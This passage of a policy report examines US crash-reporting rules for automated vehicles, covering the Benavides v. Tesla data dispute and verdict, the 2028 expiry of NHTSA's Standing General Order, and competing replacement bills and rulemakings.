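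The augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs also told the court that the log data would show the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet. These distances make a large difference at 62 mph. The table assumes that the car warned the driver as soon as it detected the obstacle, and that he began braking 1.5 seconds later at 6 m/s².

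| Detection distance | Time to impact without braking | Result of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | The car stops about a metre short |
| 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | It hits at about 57 mph |
| 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | It hits at 62 mph |

A slightly slower reaction would turn the first result into a collision. If the car had braked at 170 feet without waiting for the driver, it would still have crashed, but at about 27 mph.

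Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data was "amazingly helpful" to the company because it showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed that the system never warned him the road was ending. The video is consistent with both arguments, and a jury could not have weighed them without it.

#### The sanctions and the verdict

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it. A Tesla software engineer had testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the server copy. In April 2025 the judge refused, finding too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed data. But she found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the snapshot.

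In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the data dispute irrelevant in its request to overturn the verdict. An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the jury. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

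Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages and that the jury blamed the driver most. Business groups filed a brief the same day as the foundation, which argued that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

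Few other cases will make this much data public. Tesla had settled at least four earlier cases before trial, but these plaintiffs said they had turned down a large confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. They also relied on the police having kept the computers for five years. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today. The law that makes EDR data the owner's property would not help, because it does not cover a snapshot on the manufacturer's servers.

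## Proposals to replace the Standing General Order

The Standing General Order expires on 24 April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version. For automated vehicles, a bill in Congress would replace it with a permanent national database. NHTSA also plans to write the reporting duties into a regulation. By early December 2026, neither plan was close to completion.

### If the order lapses

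If nothing replaces the order, a robotaxi company that learns of a serious crash on 25 April 2028 would not have to report it under federal rules for automated vehicles. The company would still have to notify NHTSA of safety defects and answer questions in an investigation. The early warning rules would still apply, but they require little from small manufacturers and nothing from companies that only operate vehicles built by others. Companies would probably remain liable for earlier failures to report, as they did after the 2025 amendment.

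Without mandatory reporting, NHTSA's public crash files would stop growing. Analysts could still study older crashes, but could not track crashes as fleets expand into new cities. Investigators would no longer receive reports of minor crashes like those that revealed Avride's lane-change fault. Companies could volunteer reports, but those with the worst crash records would have the least reason to.

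NHTSA can prevent a lapse without Congress by amending the order again, as it has done three times.

### The SELF DRIVE Act's crash database

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 5 February. Gus Bilirakis of Florida then offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both versions would create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository and end the order for vehicles with an ADS once companies had to comply with the new rule. The table compares the order with the substitute.

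| | Standing General Order | SELF DRIVE Act (substitute) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | 106 named manufacturers and operators | Every manufacturer of an ADS or of a vehicle with one |
| Systems | ADS and Level 2 | ADS only |
| Serious ADS crashes | Death, hospital transport, air bag, vulnerable road user struck, tow-away | The same |
| Other ADS crashes | Damage above $1,000, or the ADS vehicle was alone or the striker | Any with a police report |
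| Deadline | 5 days after notice, or the 15th of the next month | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice, whichever is later |
| Miles driven | Not collected | Company total every quarter, for 5 to 7 years |
| Confidentiality claims | Three fields only | No limit on which fields |
| State crash reports | Allowed | Barred for the crashes the Act covers, unless identical to the federal rule |
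| Expiry | 24 April 2028 | None for crash reports |

The bill would cover new developers without NHTSA having to add them to a list, but it would place no reporting duty on companies that only operate the vehicles. It would keep the order's 30-second window.

The longer deadline would make the biggest difference in serious cases. An operator that learned on 30 November of a cyclist's injury would have until 30 December to report it, instead of 5 December. By the later date, evidence could be gone and the software changed several times. A 30-day report might be more accurate, but companies can already correct a five-day report later.

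The repository would record the time and place of each crash, the vehicles involved, any injuries, whether a local authority investigated, and a summary of the circumstances. The substitute adds whether the car was outside its operational design domain. NHTSA could ask for more, because the bill sets only the minimum contents of the rule.

The order would remain in force for Level 2 systems until it expired, and the bill would not replace it for those systems. The order would no longer apply to any vehicle equipped with an ADS, and the new duty would apply only if the ADS was engaged. Read literally, neither would cover a fatal crash in a car that has both a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature if only the Level 2 feature was on.

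#### Quarterly miles

The bill's main improvement on the order would be mileage reporting, since outsiders need miles to calculate a crash rate. Manufacturers would report the total miles driven with the ADS engaged, including the miles driven in paid service. The bill does not require them to break down the miles by city or by whether a safety driver was on board.

Suppose a company drives 4 million test miles with safety drivers and 1 million without, and has five air bag crashes, all without a safety driver. Its overall rate is one crash per million miles, but its driverless rate is five per million. The figure for paid service would help separate driverless from supervised driving only if the company charged for all of its driverless trips and none of its supervised ones.

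The requirement to report mileage would end five years after NHTSA issued the rule, though the substitute would let the agency extend it by two years if safety required it. Crash reports would continue, but analysts would no longer have the mileage data to compare with them, at a time when fleets would probably be much larger.

#### Confidentiality and the states

The public would see the repository's data, except what NHTSA withholds under its confidentiality procedures. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields. Without that limit, any company could also ask NHTSA to withhold its mileage or the speed of its car, though it would still have to justify the claim.

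State motor vehicle and transport agencies would get access to the crash data "in a timely manner", but would have to follow the same confidentiality rules. The bill would also exempt the data they receive from disclosure under federal freedom of information law.

In return, states could no longer require reports of covered crashes unless their rules were identical to the federal one. California's new crash rule copies the order, so the state would have to rewrite the rule to match the Act. The restriction would not cover California's reports on stalled vehicles and hard braking, because those do not depend on a crash.

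#### The safety case

A manufacturer could not sell an ADS or put it into interstate commerce without a safety case. The safety case would have to explain how the system detects school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys traffic law and recognises the limits of its operational design domain. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write this requirement into a safety standard, and manufacturers would hand over their safety cases only on request.

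The substitute lists other contents as optional, including how a company checks software changes before release and how it investigates near misses on the road. These items would give NHTSA the most information about how a company finds and repairs faults, so leaving them optional weakens the requirement.

### Objections and replies

The Center for Auto Safety objects that the bill would cover fewer crashes than the order and leave details hidden. The bill's text largely supports the first objection. NHTSA expects about half of initial ADS reports to be monthly, and the bill would probably exclude most of the crashes in them, since the IIHS study of Waymo suggests that few minor crashes reach the police.

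The police-report test covers some crashes that the order leaves out, such as a rear-end collision that does $800 of damage to a stopped robotaxi. Latta's original bill lacked this test, so the substitute addresses part of the objection.

The second objection is harder to judge because its strength depends on how strictly NHTSA reviews confidentiality claims. The bill would not fix a weakness of the current system, which leaves redactions in place until the agency rules on them.

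Latta presented the bill as filling gaps in public and passenger safety (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). Safety advocates and the developers' trade group, AVIA, took opposing positions (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). Supporters of a single national rule can also point to NHTSA, which wants consistent federal reporting to reduce a "patchwork" of state laws and formats (PolicyRisk, 2026, *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*).

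A patchwork of reporting rules burdens a company that must report the same crash on several forms, but California has already adopted the federal criteria and deadlines for its main crash report. Wanting a single rule is also not a reason to allow 30 days for reporting or to leave out most minor crashes.

### Driverless trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act

A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set rules for driverless trucks. Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee, introduced it in May 2026 as part of a five-year, $580 billion plan for roads, bridges, transit and rail (National Association of Counties, 2026).

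The committee's version would set federal safety requirements for automated commercial vehicles, according to Inside Global Tech. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, would enforce them and could override certain state rules. Operators would have to report incidents and keep a human on board automated school buses and automated vehicles carrying hazardous materials.

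Under the bill, the company running the truck would report crashes to the agency that oversees carriers. NHTSA would still need reports about the driving software, because a fault in it could affect every carrier using it. The bill does not direct NHTSA to write similar rules, so a company that both builds and runs driverless trucks could have to report the same crash to both agencies. If the SELF DRIVE Act also passed, the company would also file with that act's repository, which covers trucks as well as cars.

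The bill's incident reports might not match the order's, so a truck developer would need to check each crash against both sets of criteria. Industry has largely supported the bill. Critics say the bill weakens truck safety standards and clears the way for untested automated vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### Where the bills stand

On 10 February 2026, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the SELF DRIVE Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The vote split along party lines, according to Legis1. On 21 May, the full committee approved a separate vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1. The SELF DRIVE Act was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

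The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act in May, with one member of each party voting against it. The Senate had not yet written its own version in June (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). The full House had neither debated nor voted on the bill by 6 November, when fewer than 20 working days remained before the new Congress (Davis, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, 2026).

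Both bills will lapse if they do not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and neither is likely to do so. Congress has extended the existing transport programmes only to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*), so it will need to pass another extension or a new law.

The trucking provisions are more likely to return than the SELF DRIVE Act. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, told Politico that its members would not start from scratch. The SELF DRIVE Act passed its subcommittee by one vote under a Republican majority and would need Democratic support. Its sponsors would also have to change its dates, because it gave NHTSA until 30 September 2026 to create the repository.

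### NHTSA's own plans

NHTSA can replace the order with a regulation. The law firm Honigman's note *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* described a plan to propose one in November, a date that has since passed. The federal regulatory agenda of July 2026 still listed the rulemaking as continuing, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

NHTSA will probably have to extend the order. The agency proposed its rule on longer EDR recordings in 2022 and finished it in December 2024. A reporting rule that took as long would not be finished before the order expires, even if NHTSA proposed it now.

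#### The withdrawn voluntary programme

In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, for manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators. Participants would have provided safety information and regular reports in return for a tailored route to exemptions from federal requirements. The reports would have differed between two levels of participation, and NHTSA planned to publish data about participants (PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025)).

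NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, while safety advocates had argued that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough. The agency said newer initiatives, including its expanded exemption programme, served its aims better.

Those objections were sound with regard to crash data. A company that already ran its software on ordinary cars would have had little need for an exemption, and therefore little reason to join. Comparing companies would have been the biggest problem, because outsiders would have had extra data only on those that volunteered.

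#### A rule on driving performance

The other project, RIN 2127-AM99, would set the planned federal tests of driving skills. NHTSA also intends to identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes" for each skill, according to the agenda text that Sidley quotes.

One metric, for example, might be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA had to open an investigation to get such figures from Waymo. If the rule required companies to report them regularly, the agency could find dangerous driving before it caused a crash. Using the metrics only in tests before sale would not allow this kind of monitoring.

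In July 2026 the project was heading toward an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that comes before a proposed rule. Claims Journal reported that Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, told Bloomberg the aim was objective standards that would let a manufacturer know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complied. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about nine months after the order expires. A rule finished near the end of the term would come too late to prevent a gap in reporting.

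### The $400 scrape under each option

The proposals to replace the Standing General Order would treat minor crashes very differently, such as the one in San Francisco on 17 November 2026, when a robotaxi scraped a parked car, causing $400 of damage and no injuries.

| Option | Federal report on the scrape |
|---|---|
| The order as it stands | Monthly report, due 15 December, because the robotaxi struck another vehicle |
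| The order expires without a replacement | None |
| A regulation that copies the order | Monthly report, as now |
| SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | None |
| SELF DRIVE Act, substitute | None, unless there is a police report; then due 17 December |
| BUILD America 250 Act | No new report, because a robotaxi is not a truck or bus |
| AV STEP, had it survived | The order's monthly report, plus whatever a participant had agreed to provide |
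| ADS performance rule | No crash report unless NHTSA adds one, but its metrics could count contact with parked cars |

The substitute does not define "a police report". California law requires the robotaxi company to notify the police of the scrape, but a phone call may not produce a written report. If the call does produce one, the company would report the scrape to NHTSA, and the state could not demand a different report. Otherwise, NHTSA would receive no report, but the state could still require its own.
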